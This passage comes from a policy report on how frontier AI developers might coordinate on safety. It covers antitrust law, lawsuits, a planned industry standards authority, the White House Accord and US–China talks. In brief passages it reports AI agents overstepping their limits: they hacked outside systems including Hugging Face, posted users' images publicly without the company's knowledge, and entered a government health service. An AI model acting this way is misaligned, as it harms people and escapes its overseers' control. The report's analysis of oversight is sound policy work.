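Felstead proposes that Congress amend the research act to allow restrictions on output that demonstrably reduce a specific danger, with a time limit and a transparent review process. Congress could also require every developer to stop at a set danger threshold. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, since companies that obey a law are not conspiring. Neither change seems likely soon. Huamani reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said "there is no world" in which he would let such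 powerful companies collaborate under an exemption. Trump has also rejected the companies' calls for regulation.

### The Justice Department's position

The department has shown no sign of granting a waiver, and it does not appear to have taken a public position on the subscribers' case. In April, five months before Amodei's essay, the acting head of its antitrust division, Omeed Assefi, said the United States should be "a giant in the AI space", but that companies should not break the rules on sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). In July Trump nominated Adam Candeub to run the division permanently.

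Companies have had no official guidance on collaborating with competitors since December 2024, when the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their guidelines from 2000. American Action Forum, a policy research group, quotes the agencies as saying that the guidelines relied on outdated methods and failed to address new technologies such as AI. On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked for views on a replacement, and several groups urged them to protect safety work. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026) asked for safe harbours, which are kinds of conduct the agencies promise to treat as lawful, for AI safety and cybersecurity. Mercatus Center asked for greater certainty about standards and safety testing.

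Restoring the old text would not be enough for the leading developers. Under that text, most collaborations were presumed lawful if the participants together held no more than 20% of the market, as ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google together would almost certainly exceed that limit in any market for leading AI models. They would need a rule about what they may do together regardless of their market share.

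Companies can also ask the department to review a specific plan in advance. Felstead considers this more onerous than new guidelines, but it would let the department examine the exact terms of a proposed pause. No frontier developer is publicly known to have asked for such a review.

In other industries, the department has taken a strict view of rivals that share information through an intermediary. In March it filed a statement in a case about turkey producers, who allegedly exchanged confidential prices through a service called Agri Stats and used them to reduce the supply of turkey (Arnold & Porter, 2026). The department took no position on who should win. An AI auditor that told one developer when another had stopped training would share different information for a different purpose. But a plaintiff could say that in both arrangements, rivals passed private information through a third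 party and then produced less.

The White House itself has brought the defendants together. Eleven days after the subscribers sued, Trump and the leading companies signed a voluntary accord that provides for regular meetings. Legal 500 notes that the accord gives the companies no immunity.

### The charge that pacing is a cartel

Some critics think that a slowdown would mainly protect the leading companies from competition. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* makes this argument most fully. On this view, new rules would burden start-ups more than companies with large legal departments, and could restrict open-weight models, which anyone can run or alter and which compete with Anthropic's paid products. An agreement to slow down would also save the leading companies money. Each spends heavily because its rivals do, and with an agreement they could all cut back without fear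 of being overtaken.

The article compares the plan with two episodes in American history. During the Great Depression, Gerard Swope, the president of General Electric, promoted trade associations that would keep prices high with the government's help. His ideas influenced the National Recovery Administration, which let industries coordinate. In the second episode, railway companies wanted the law to require them to publish their rates. Published rates let members of a cartel see who was secretly offering discounts. The article argues that embedded evaluators would similarly reveal which AI companies were breaking the agreement.

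The railway comparison is the most telling, because a safety agreement and a cartel both need a way to catch members who cheat. A real safety agreement might also raise its members' profits, as it can in Fudenberg and Koh's model, so higher profits alone would not show which kind of agreement it was.

The best reply is that a cartel makes money by charging customers more or selling them less, while pacing would limit only the most powerful new models. Companies could still compete on price and sell as much access to existing models as they liked. Pacing would also save them less money than the critics suppose, because many of Anthropic's computing contracts require payment whether or not it uses the capacity. And limiting the most powerful models would help companies that are behind to catch up, which a leader trying to protect its position would not normally want.

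This reply depends on the details of the agreement. A rule that applied only to the largest training runs would leave most start-ups and open-weight developers alone, but one that made every developer pay for a lengthy audit would protect the leaders, even if that was not the intent. Customers and smaller rivals would have good reason to be suspicious of an agreement that had no end date, or that let its members decide when a competitor was safe enough. Felstead supports a narrow exemption but wants conditions that would stop companies from using it as cover for ordinary collusion.

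The article also questions whether the evaluators are independent. It says METR receives funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Even if METR is unbiased, these ties matter if evaluators are to judge whether rivals have kept an agreement, because companies without such ties will want assurance of equal treatment.

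### The nonprofits' suit

On 12 November, four nonprofits sued the same four companies and Meta for nearly the opposite reason. Head Topics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX*, a summary of an Associated Press report, names the nonprofits as the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI.

| | Subscribers | Nonprofits |
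| --- | --- | --- |
| Court | Federal court for the Northern District of California | San Francisco Superior Court, a state court |
| Main law | Sherman Act | A California law on unfair competition |
| Complaint | The companies agreed to slow down | The companies are developing dangerous models |
| Alleged harm | Subscriptions are worth less | Danger to public health, interference with computer systems, and resources that the nonprofits had to divert |
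| What the companies should do | Decide separately how fast to go | Stop developing and deploying new models until safety measures catch up |

The nonprofits rely partly on the companies' own warnings. Amodei, for example, has put the chance that AI's future goes really badly at one in four. Such statements help show that the companies knew of the danger, but the nonprofits must also persuade a judge that it justifies stopping five of the industry's largest companies. They can point to past cyberattacks, which are easier to prove than a future catastrophe but might justify only a narrower order.

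A company could satisfy both sets of plaintiffs by stopping on its own, but it would fall behind. If the nonprofits won, a judge would order all five developers to halt at the same time, so none would fall behind the others or have to make an agreement with a rival. But the order would not bind developers outside the case, such as Mistral or the Chinese companies.

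## The companies' planned standards authority and the White House Accord

Developers take less legal risk by agreeing on safety standards than by agreeing to slow down, and in 2026 they began two efforts to set such standards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are planning a self-regulatory organisation, an industry-run body that writes rules for its members and may discipline them. Those three, along with Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia, have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House on how each will supervise its own models.

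### Hassabis's proposal

In July 2026, Hassabis proposed in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the United States create a standards body for the most powerful AI models. Developers would pay most of its costs, and the federal government would oversee it. The body would choose benchmarks (standard tests of ability) and treat any model that scored high enough as a frontier model. It would then test those models for dangerous skills in cyberattacks and biology, for signs of deception and for attempts to get round safeguards. Weaker models from start-ups and universities would be exempt.

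At first, developers would volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. Once the tests proved reliable, all frontier models, including foreign and open-weight ones, would have to pass them before deployment in the United States. If the danger became serious enough, the body could also coordinate a slowdown among the developers.

Like the tests that OpenAI and Anthropic ran on each other's models, the plan does not cover models that a company uses only internally, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. The phrase "up to 30 days" also sets no minimum, so a company could hand over a model the day before launch.

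Hassabis told Axios that independent members should hold a majority on the board and that he wanted the body running before the end of the year (*Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog*, 2026). Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Altman called the proposal "thoughtful", Musk thought it was a good starting point, and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, endorsed it. Even Sacks, who has generally opposed regulating technology, preferred the proposal to direct government regulation of frontier AI.

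Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all wanted outsiders to test frontier models before release and wanted the United States to set the terms. They differed mainly on who should be in charge. Amodei preferred a government agency like the one that regulates aviation, with power to block unsafe models.

The companies also had a selfish reason to want clear rules, because a predictable 30-day review would disrupt a developer's business less than an order that could arrive at any time. When the government restricted Anthropic's most powerful models in June, the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without an established procedure. OpenAI then agreed to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to government-vetted partners, hoping to avoid the same treatment.

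### A private body without the government

The Trump administration considered a version of the plan in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates financial markets, would supervise the new body. That version stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026).

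The companies carried on without it. etnet's *Anthropic、OpenAI及Google擬合作成立AI產業安全標準機構* (2026) reported on 14 September that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had held several working group meetings since July. Altman said that the leading developers had to create a safety body even if the government did not back it. OpenAI confirmed the next day that it was working with the other two, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The three had therefore been in regular private contact about safety before Amodei published his essay, which may be relevant to the subscribers' lawyers.

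On 24 September The Information reported that the companies planned to start the body without government oversight, by the end of the year or early in 2027. Its working title is the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. It would turn the companies' safety promises into specific, testable standards. Stan adds that these would cover testing before release, reporting safety incidents and certifying outside auditors.

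The companies had not decided whether the authority would test models itself or only write the standards, according to The Information's report. They had approached two possible chief executives: Sriram Krishnan, a former White House adviser on AI, and Arati Prabhakar, a former director of the White House science office. It is unclear whether the companies will keep Hassabis's independent majority on the board, or what the authority could do to a member that broke its rules.

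The authority had probably not started work by early December. A news aggregator reported a formal launch in early October, but none of the three companies is known to have announced one. On 30 November OpenAI was still complaining that it often did not know its rivals' standards, which would be surprising if it had already helped set up a working standards body.

Hassabis now has more time for the project but less authority over Google's models. He gave up running Google's AI work in August but remains chair of Google DeepMind and has said he will devote more time to policy, according to The National's *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* (2026). At Buckingham Palace on 4 December, he supported principles that the industry had helped to write and that are not meant to shape future regulation.

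The known founders do not include Meta, xAI, Microsoft, Amazon, Mistral or Cohere. Aidan Gomez, Cohere's chief executive, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. He agreed that AI needs guardrails but objected to the largest developers writing them. If the authority required a lengthy test, companies outside it could skip the test and release sooner. Some of these companies might join later, since Musk and Nadella liked the July proposal, but the version they praised had government backing.

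Without government involvement, the authority would also struggle to coordinate a slowdown. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that antitrust law did not apply to the commission rates that stock exchanges fixed, because Congress had put those rates under the SEC's supervision. A private AI body could not claim that protection, so its members would face the same legal risk as if they had agreed to slow down on their own.

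### How the brokers' regulator works

Hassabis based his plan on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that regulates American brokerage firms and is funded by them. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities for the public to belong. FINRA writes rules, inspects its members and punishes those that break them. If a broker steals from a client, FINRA can fine the firm and ban the broker from the industry. The ban works because no member firm may then employ him and he cannot lawfully do the same work elsewhere.

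The SEC, in turn, supervises FINRA. It must approve most of FINRA's new rules, can inspect FINRA, and hears appeals from firms and brokers that FINRA has punished. FINRA therefore can't easily ignore misconduct or write rules that suit only its largest members.

Even so, critics consider FINRA too gentle. Kahn reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren has accused it of favouring the firms that pay for it over their customers. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said its fines are so low that some large brokers would rather pay them occasionally than spend the money needed to comply. In the first year after FINRA gained the power to label risky firms "restricted", it labelled none, although SLCG, an economic consulting firm, identified at least 13 that deserved the label.

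Companies would not be legally required to join the planned AI authority, no agency would supervise it, and nobody has said whether it could impose fines. Modest fines would hardly matter to companies of this size. A $10 million fine would equal about two hours of OpenAI's recent payments to Microsoft. Expulsion would also be a weak threat, because an expelled developer could keep selling its models.

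Membership could become valuable in other ways. Hassabis thinks companies will want the prestige of having a model tested as a frontier model. Hospitals and banks might refuse to buy a model that had not passed, and insurers might charge its developer more. None of this has happened yet, but such pressure has worked in one American industry.

### The nuclear operators' institute

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of the year, the American companies that ran nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to improve safety across the industry. No law required them to join, but they all did.

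INPO sends teams of experts, some from other companies' plants, to inspect each plant roughly every two years. The team watches people work, compares them with the best in the industry and gives the plant a grade. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shows them to the chief executives of all the member companies at a yearly meeting, where those with poor grades have to face their peers. The industry's own insurer considers the grades when it sets premiums.

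In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees argues that this worked because the nuclear companies shared a fear. The public did not distinguish between them, so a serious accident at any plant could have closed them all. Each company therefore had a direct interest in how safely the others worked.

The average reactor shut down automatically without warning about seven times in 1980 and less than once a year by the late 1990s. INPO probably deserves some credit, but the government's Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tightened its rules after the accident, and nobody can cleanly separate the two effects.

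Rees's account of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much INPO needed the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's managers for years with little result. In 1987 the Commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and ordered the plant to close. INPO then took its criticism to the company's board, and the two most senior executives left. INPO also missed damage during its visits to the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

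### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry had a similar shock in December 1984, when a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1988 the main American trade association adopted Responsible Care, a programme that Canadian companies had started three years earlier. Members had to accept its codes on matters such as preventing pollution and accidents. But they mostly assessed themselves, and the association did not publish individual results or expel companies that fell short.

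King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether the programme reduced pollution. They compared members with other chemical companies, allowing for size and type of business, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government, for 1987 to 1996. Companies that polluted more than others in their line of business were more likely to take part. Once the programme began, members did not improve faster than non-members, and the evidence suggested that they improved more slowly.

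King and Lenox concluded that the programme attracted companies that wanted its good name without doing the work it required, because nobody punished them for doing little. The programme might still have improved the whole industry if non-members copied its methods, a benefit that comparing members with non-members could miss. But copying is unlikely to fully explain their result, since members had signed up to the codes and should still have changed at least as quickly as non-members.

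Later research is more mixed. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) estimated that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution, weighted by toxicity, than comparable plants whose owners did not take part. But in a companion study they found that the programme cut accidents at members' plants by about two-thirds. An explosion can kill a company's own workers and destroy its equipment, while much of the harm from pollution falls on people outside the factory. The programme may therefore have worked best where members already had a strong reason of their own to be careful.

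### What made the difference

| | FINRA | INPO | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Planned AI authority |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who belongs | Almost every brokerage firm, by law | Every US nuclear operator, by choice | Members of the main trade association | Three founders |
| Who checks | FINRA's own examiners | Visiting teams from INPO and other plants | Mostly the companies themselves | Probably auditors that the authority certifies |
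| What failure costs | Fines, suspension or expulsion from the business | Shame before other chief executives and dearer insurance | Almost nothing | Not known |
| Which agency stands behind it | SEC | Nuclear Regulatory Commission | None | None |

INPO and Responsible Care both began after a disaster and had wide support. Unlike Responsible Care, INPO sent outsiders to inspect plants, made bad results painful for the people in charge, and had a regulator behind it that could close a plant. Outside auditors would do the inspecting for the AI authority. The authority could also fairly easily make bad results painful for executives, for example by letting every member's chief executive see how the others had scored. Only a government can provide a regulator with the power to shut down an operation.

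AI developers also compete much more directly than the nuclear companies did. Most American electricity companies in the 1980s had a monopoly in their own area, so an engineer from one could inspect another's plant without giving their employer a competitive advantage. An OpenAI engineer inspecting Anthropic would learn a lot that OpenAI could use. The authority would therefore need inspectors from outside the industry, who are harder to find and may know less about the newest models.

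The nuclear industry united because its companies feared that an accident at one would hurt them all, and AI developers share some of that fear. After the Hugging Face attack, politicians and journalists questioned the safety of the whole AI industry, and the nonprofits that sued in November want all five leading developers to stop. A company that expects to suffer for a rival's accident has a reason to inspect that rival. But the fear is weaker among AI developers, because customers can switch from a company that has an accident to a rival.

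### The White House Accord

While the three companies were planning their authority, the White House arranged an agreement with more members and less ambitious terms. On 29 September 2026 Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's preferred name for advanced AI, with leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes most of the text. Each company promises four layers of control:

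- **Internal controls** that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. They should cover cyber, biological and chemical dangers and stop models from hacking other systems.
- **An internal team** that checks whether those controls work and makes sure that problems get fixed.
- **An outside auditor or evaluator** that makes its own assessment of the controls.
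- **An independent committee of the board** that receives reports from both and sees that the company acts on them.

The fourth layer could matter more than it seems to, because executives will find it harder to bury a safety warning if the team that gives it can take it straight to independent directors. According to Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, the New York Times reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before its models began hacking outside systems. The directors must still be willing to overrule the executives, which the Accord can't guarantee.

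The six companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This is the only commitment that requires them to work together. The four layers are promises that each company keeps or breaks on its own. Each company reports to its own board, so its rivals learn nothing from the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord names no common auditor or testing method. Anthropic and Meta could therefore each hire an auditor and get results that nobody can compare.

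Each signatory could read the Accord in its own way. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start", while Sacks announced that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg had opposed a joint slowdown two weeks earlier, but he called the Accord a significant positive step in a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders*. His support is consistent with his earlier position, because the text opens by making every company responsible for its own technology, much as he had argued. Meta and xAI probably signed because the Accord left them free to decide how fast to develop their systems.

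The newsletter AI Central was much harsher. It pointed out that the document is only 308 words long and originally set no deadlines or penalties, and argued that every signatory already had all four layers. The companies had therefore agreed to less than several of them had publicly demanded that month. The criticism is mostly fair, but having a safety team is different from having someone check that its controls work. OpenAI, for example, had controls in July when its agents attacked Hugging Face.

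The Accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". If Congress did so, companies outside the Accord would have to follow rules that its six signatories had helped write.

### The deadlines agreed in December

The companies met White House officials on 3 December and agreed on dates for carrying out the Accord. The Standard published the terms of the White House statement.

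| Deadline | What each company should have done | Position in early December |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 31 December 2026 | Formed an internal team and hired an external auditor to monitor model safety | OpenAI and Anthropic have outside evaluators; no appointment under the Accord is known at the other four |
| 31 December 2026 | Announced a process for controls that monitor its models and keep them out of other systems | No announcement under this deadline known |
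| 31 January 2027 | Put minimum internal standards for its controls in place | Not yet due |
| 31 January 2027 | Held a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance | Not yet due; companies only "will aim" to do this |

The dates are an improvement because, as things stood in September, a company could have kept saying indefinitely that it was working on the four layers. From January, anyone can ask Meta or xAI to name its auditor. All six companies also accepted the same dates, so none has to go first.

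The deadlines are less strict about quality. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December, give it very little access and still meet the first deadline. OpenAI says its narrow pilots with outside evaluators satisfy the Accord, which shows how this could happen. No one has said who sets the "minimum" standards due in January, and the word means little if each company writes its own. The planned authority could write one set for all the companies, which would be a sensible way to connect the two projects. But Meta, xAI and Nvidia would then have to accept standards from a body that three of their competitors and customers had designed.

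### Can the industry police itself?

Dave Karpf, a critic of the technology industry, thinks this whole approach is a mistake. His *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) responds to Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators, but its argument applies equally to the authority and the Accord. Karpf points out that the bank supervisors Amodei took as his model are in banks only because the government requires them to be, and that their presence matters because the government can impose severe fines.

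Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators aren't independent if they earn that much from people with a financial interest in the company. If they earn a fifth of it for similar work alongside the company's staff, they will eventually apply for a job there and may avoid offending a future employer. Karpf compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the energy company Enron's accounts while earning large fees from it. Enron collapsed in 2001, and Andersen soon afterwards.

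Amodei in effect replies that he also wants laws requiring embedded evaluators and tests that could block a release. Karpf's claim that Amodei would trust the industry to regulate itself is therefore too strong. Karpf also complains that Amodei supports only rules that help Anthropic. A legal duty to do what Anthropic already does fits that description, though a rule that helps one company can still be a good rule.

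Supporters of a voluntary start can also say that nothing better is available. Kahn doubts that FINRA is the right model but thinks it may be the closest thing to regulation that the current administration will accept. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation may also lack the skills and money to test the most advanced models, according to people involved in planning the authority, who have an interest in saying so. The center's director resigned in July after about three months in the job.

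Karpf's point about pay is weaker for METR, which can afford to work without fees. His point about power is stronger, because Anthropic can end METR's access whenever it likes, whereas a bank can't turn its supervisors away. The nuclear industry's experience mostly supports him too, since INPO got what it wanted at Peach Bottom only after the government had closed the plant.

A voluntary body is still worth having if it leads to a compulsory one. INPO's inspectors learned what a well-run nuclear plant looks like, and an AI authority could learn which tests predict real accidents before Congress writes any into law. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI who now runs a safety non-profit, accepts the practical case for starting with a voluntary body but wants "a clear and precise roadmap" from voluntary to mandatory rules. The companies have not published one, and without it a voluntary body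 could delay a law by making it seem unnecessary. Sacks's reaction to the Accord suggests that some officials already think a law is unnecessary.

### Could the Federal Trade Commission enforce the promises?

Karpf cites former FTC chair Lina Khan as saying that the agency could do much more with the law it already has. That law prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A company can break it by making a public promise that misleads reasonable customers about something that matters to them, even if no statute required the promise. A voluntary commitment can therefore have legal consequences.

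The FTC has often used this power in privacy cases. In 2011 it accused Facebook (now Meta) of telling users that their information would stay private and then sharing it. Facebook settled and accepted an order governing its privacy practices, and in 2019 it paid $5 billion for violating that order. The method is powerful but slow, because the FTC generally can't fine a company for a first deception of this kind. It has to obtain an order first, and can then impose heavy penalties if the company disobeys.

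Suppose xAI announces in January that it has hired an independent auditor, but the auditor is a consultant who never saw a model. The FTC could argue that xAI had deceived its customers. The Accord's text would help the FTC's case, because it describes the four layers as a way to give customers and the public confidence in the technology. A case over whether controls were "robust" would be much harder, since a company can say that it thought they were. If a board committee fails to meet by 31 January, the company can say that it only promised to aim for that date.

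The FTC is already investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. It disclosed the inquiry on 30 September, after it had been running for weeks. AI Central reported that the inquiry concerns how the companies contained their agents and what they disclosed about a series of incidents, and that the agency planned to demand documents and compel testimony from executives and METR. The inquiry is not known to cover the Accord. In one of the incidents, OpenAI's agents posted users' images on public websites without the company's knowledge. If OpenAI had told those users that their images would stay private, a case over that promise would be more familiar to the FTC than one over the Accord.

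METR's findings would carry more weight if it had to testify and a regulator could act on them, which partly answers Karpf. But companies may show an evaluator less if they expect the FTC to question it afterwards, and no one can force them to give the evaluator access.

The agency's leadership makes enforcement harder to predict. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, attended the White House lunch on the day of the signing, but he has described the developers' safety campaign as a way to shut out competitors by raising the cost of compliance. He might be glad to catch a developer in a false claim, though he seems less likely to insist that developers spend more on controls he suspects protect them from competition.

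Enforcement could also make the companies more cautious about what they promise. A lawyer who fears the FTC will advise a client to write "will aim to" instead of "will", as the companies did for their board committees. A company can also openly withdraw a promise it no longer wants to keep, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. The FTC would have little to enforce from that day on.

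## How cooperation among Western companies differs from international coordination

The White House Accord covers six American companies, and the planned standards authority would start with three. Neither includes developers in China, who could keep going while the Americans slowed down. Governments could bring those developers into an agreement, and they can compel unwilling companies to join. But the United States would find it much harder to check a promise from China than OpenAI would to check one from Anthropic, and either government might gain more than a company would by breaking its word.

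### Which companies sign which promises

In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul hosted by Britain and South Korea, 16 AI companies from three continents signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The signatories included all five leading Western developers and China's Zhipu AI. Each company promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, to define the risks it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below that limit. But each company set its own limit and decided for itself whether it had reached it, and nobody could punish a company that broke its promise. By the deadline, xAI had published only a draft.

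The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding on every company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. A company can follow the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the European Commission was due to gain the power to impose them in August 2026. A developer with revenue of $50 billion could therefore be fined up to $1.5 billion. Meta refused to sign the code, arguing that it created legal uncertainty and went further than the Act, but Meta still has to obey the Act.

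Six states, ten companies and four non-profits signed the Paris Call for AI safety and security on 9 November 2026, around a remote meeting convened by the French president, Emmanuel Macron. Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026) gives the full list from the Canadian prime minister's office. The states are Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway. The companies are Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia.

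The signatories pledged to build a common framework for testing advanced models and managing their risks, to accept responsibility and accountability, and to share information and early warnings. According to BetaKit, a Canadian technology news site, the companies agreed to allow some independent testing and to shut down systems that go wrong. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the tests should cover loss of control as well as malicious use, and that non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

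The directory could be the most useful part for companies that want to coordinate. OpenAI could use it to look up how Anthropic's or Mistral's models had done. The directory would be much less help with Google or Meta, which did not sign. xAI, the United States and China did not sign either. The French presidency announced no timetable and no penalties.

None of the five leading Western developers is based in any of the six states. France, Finland and the Netherlands can act through the AI Act, but they could do so before the Call. But the Call did attract smaller rivals. Cohere, whose chief executive had accused the leading American companies of forming a cartel, signed the same text as OpenAI and Anthropic. Smaller companies may find common standards easier to accept when governments convene the meeting.

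The Dumfries House Principles require even less. King Charles III presented them at Buckingham Palace on 4 December to executives from Google DeepMind, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon. One principle, quoted in The National, is that developers and deployers "should share a proportionate responsibility for foreseeable harms". A developer that endorses this can hardly put all the blame on a bank that predictably misuses its model. But the principles are not designed to shape regulation and create no legal duties, so a company that ignored them would risk only its reputation.

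| Text | OpenAI and Anthropic | Google | Meta | xAI | Chinese developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seoul commitments (May 2024) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | Zhipu AI signed |
| EU code (July 2025) | Signed | Signed | Refused | Signed only the safety and security chapter | No large developer at launch |
| White House Accord (September 2026) | Signed | Signed | Signed | Signed | None |
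| Paris Call (November 2026) | Signed | Did not sign | Did not sign | Not on the list | None |

All five companies signed the two texts that let each company judge its own risks or choose its own auditor. Meta and xAI held back from the EU code, which a regulator can use against them. Strictness does not fully explain who signed, since Google accepted the EU code but stayed out of the much weaker Paris Call. Google has to obey the AI Act anyway, and signing the code makes that simpler. The Paris Call offered no such benefit, and the US government had stayed out of it too.

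### What the United States and China agreed

The United States and China, the two governments missing from the Paris Call, were already talking to each other. Shortly before Xi Jinping visited Washington in September 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng agreed to hold a formal dialogue on AI and set up an emergency line for incidents. According to Now Finance's *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*, Bessent wanted the two sides to agree on the main dangers, including runaway agents and non-state hackers. He also said AI laboratories were responsible for their own agents and could slow down at any time.

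The official statements after the summit are nearly the same. The table uses the texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) and the comparison in EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

| | United States | China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
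| Purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| Channel for incidents | Agreed | Agreed |
| Testing models before release | On the agenda, according to Bessent | Not in the public summary |

*US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026) notes that neither government promised to slow down. Before the summit, Trump said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and claimed that China held the same position. Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026) reports that Xi was more measured and said AI must always remain under human control.

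The channel could matter if an AI agent crossed a border. In June 2026 an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model reached individual patient records. Australia, an American ally, had little reason to suspect an attack. If the model had entered a Chinese hospital network instead, Beijing might have thought the US government had sent it. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, says it is unclear how either government would persuade the other that such an intrusion was an accident.

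Before Washington could use the channel, the company would have to tell it about the incident. Paul Triolo, a technology policy consultant, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both countries would need domestic rules requiring major developers to report serious incidents, and then a shared threshold for telling the other government. He also expected them to need technical staff to run the channel. By mid-November neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel, which incidents would count, or what should happen after an alert.

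Chinese commentators had more detailed plans. Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to China's state broadcaster, wrote in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么* that the November round should begin by defining what counts as a major risk. It also called for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what would happen if a side failed to report. Such rules would make reporting through the channel mandatory, which the September texts do not do.

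### Did the November exchange take place?

Trump and Xi talked about AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but hadn't discussed what that meant, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day he said that the United States opposed global regulation that could stifle the technology. China's foreign ministry said that Xi had called for the two countries to coordinate on safety, but it gave no specific mechanism, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

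Bessent later said the two leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks mentions this. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor it.

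The leaders' conversation could count as the promised exchange if the September texts are read loosely. The officials' round seems to have been a separate event. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as due that month, and the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News gave the date as the 27th in *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. There is no public confirmation that it took place. The two governments could have met without announcing it, but an announcement would have done them little harm, so a postponement is at least as likely.

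### Companies and states compared

| | Leading Western companies | United States and China |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parties | Five | Two, but each must also control its own developers |
| Shared law | All five are based in the United States | No court that could compel either |
| Ability to verify | Outside evaluators already work inside two of them | Intelligence, chip records and whatever each side volunteers |
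| Power to punish | Bad publicity, or expulsion from a voluntary body | Fines and closures at home; tariffs and export bans abroad |
| Exposure to antitrust law | High for a joint limit on pace | Very low |
| What a cheat would gain | Customers, investors and a few months' lead | Possibly a lasting military and economic advantage |

Verification is easier among Western companies than between the United States and China. METR's access to Anthropic and OpenAI is patchy, but either company could widen it at any time by signing a new agreement. An American evaluator at a Chinese laboratory, or a Chinese evaluator at Anthropic, would need the approval of two governments that suspect each other of spying. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, thinks the two countries might start by sharing limited, non-sensitive technical information. That would help them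 understand each other's tests, but it wouldn't show whether either had stopped a training run.

Chip sales give the American government some evidence about China's progress, since they show roughly how much advanced American hardware Chinese companies can buy legally. That evidence is getting weaker. Bessent says Chinese orders for the H200, the most powerful Nvidia processor licensed for sale to Chinese buyers, have dried up as the country develops its own chips. Sales records also leave out smuggled chips.

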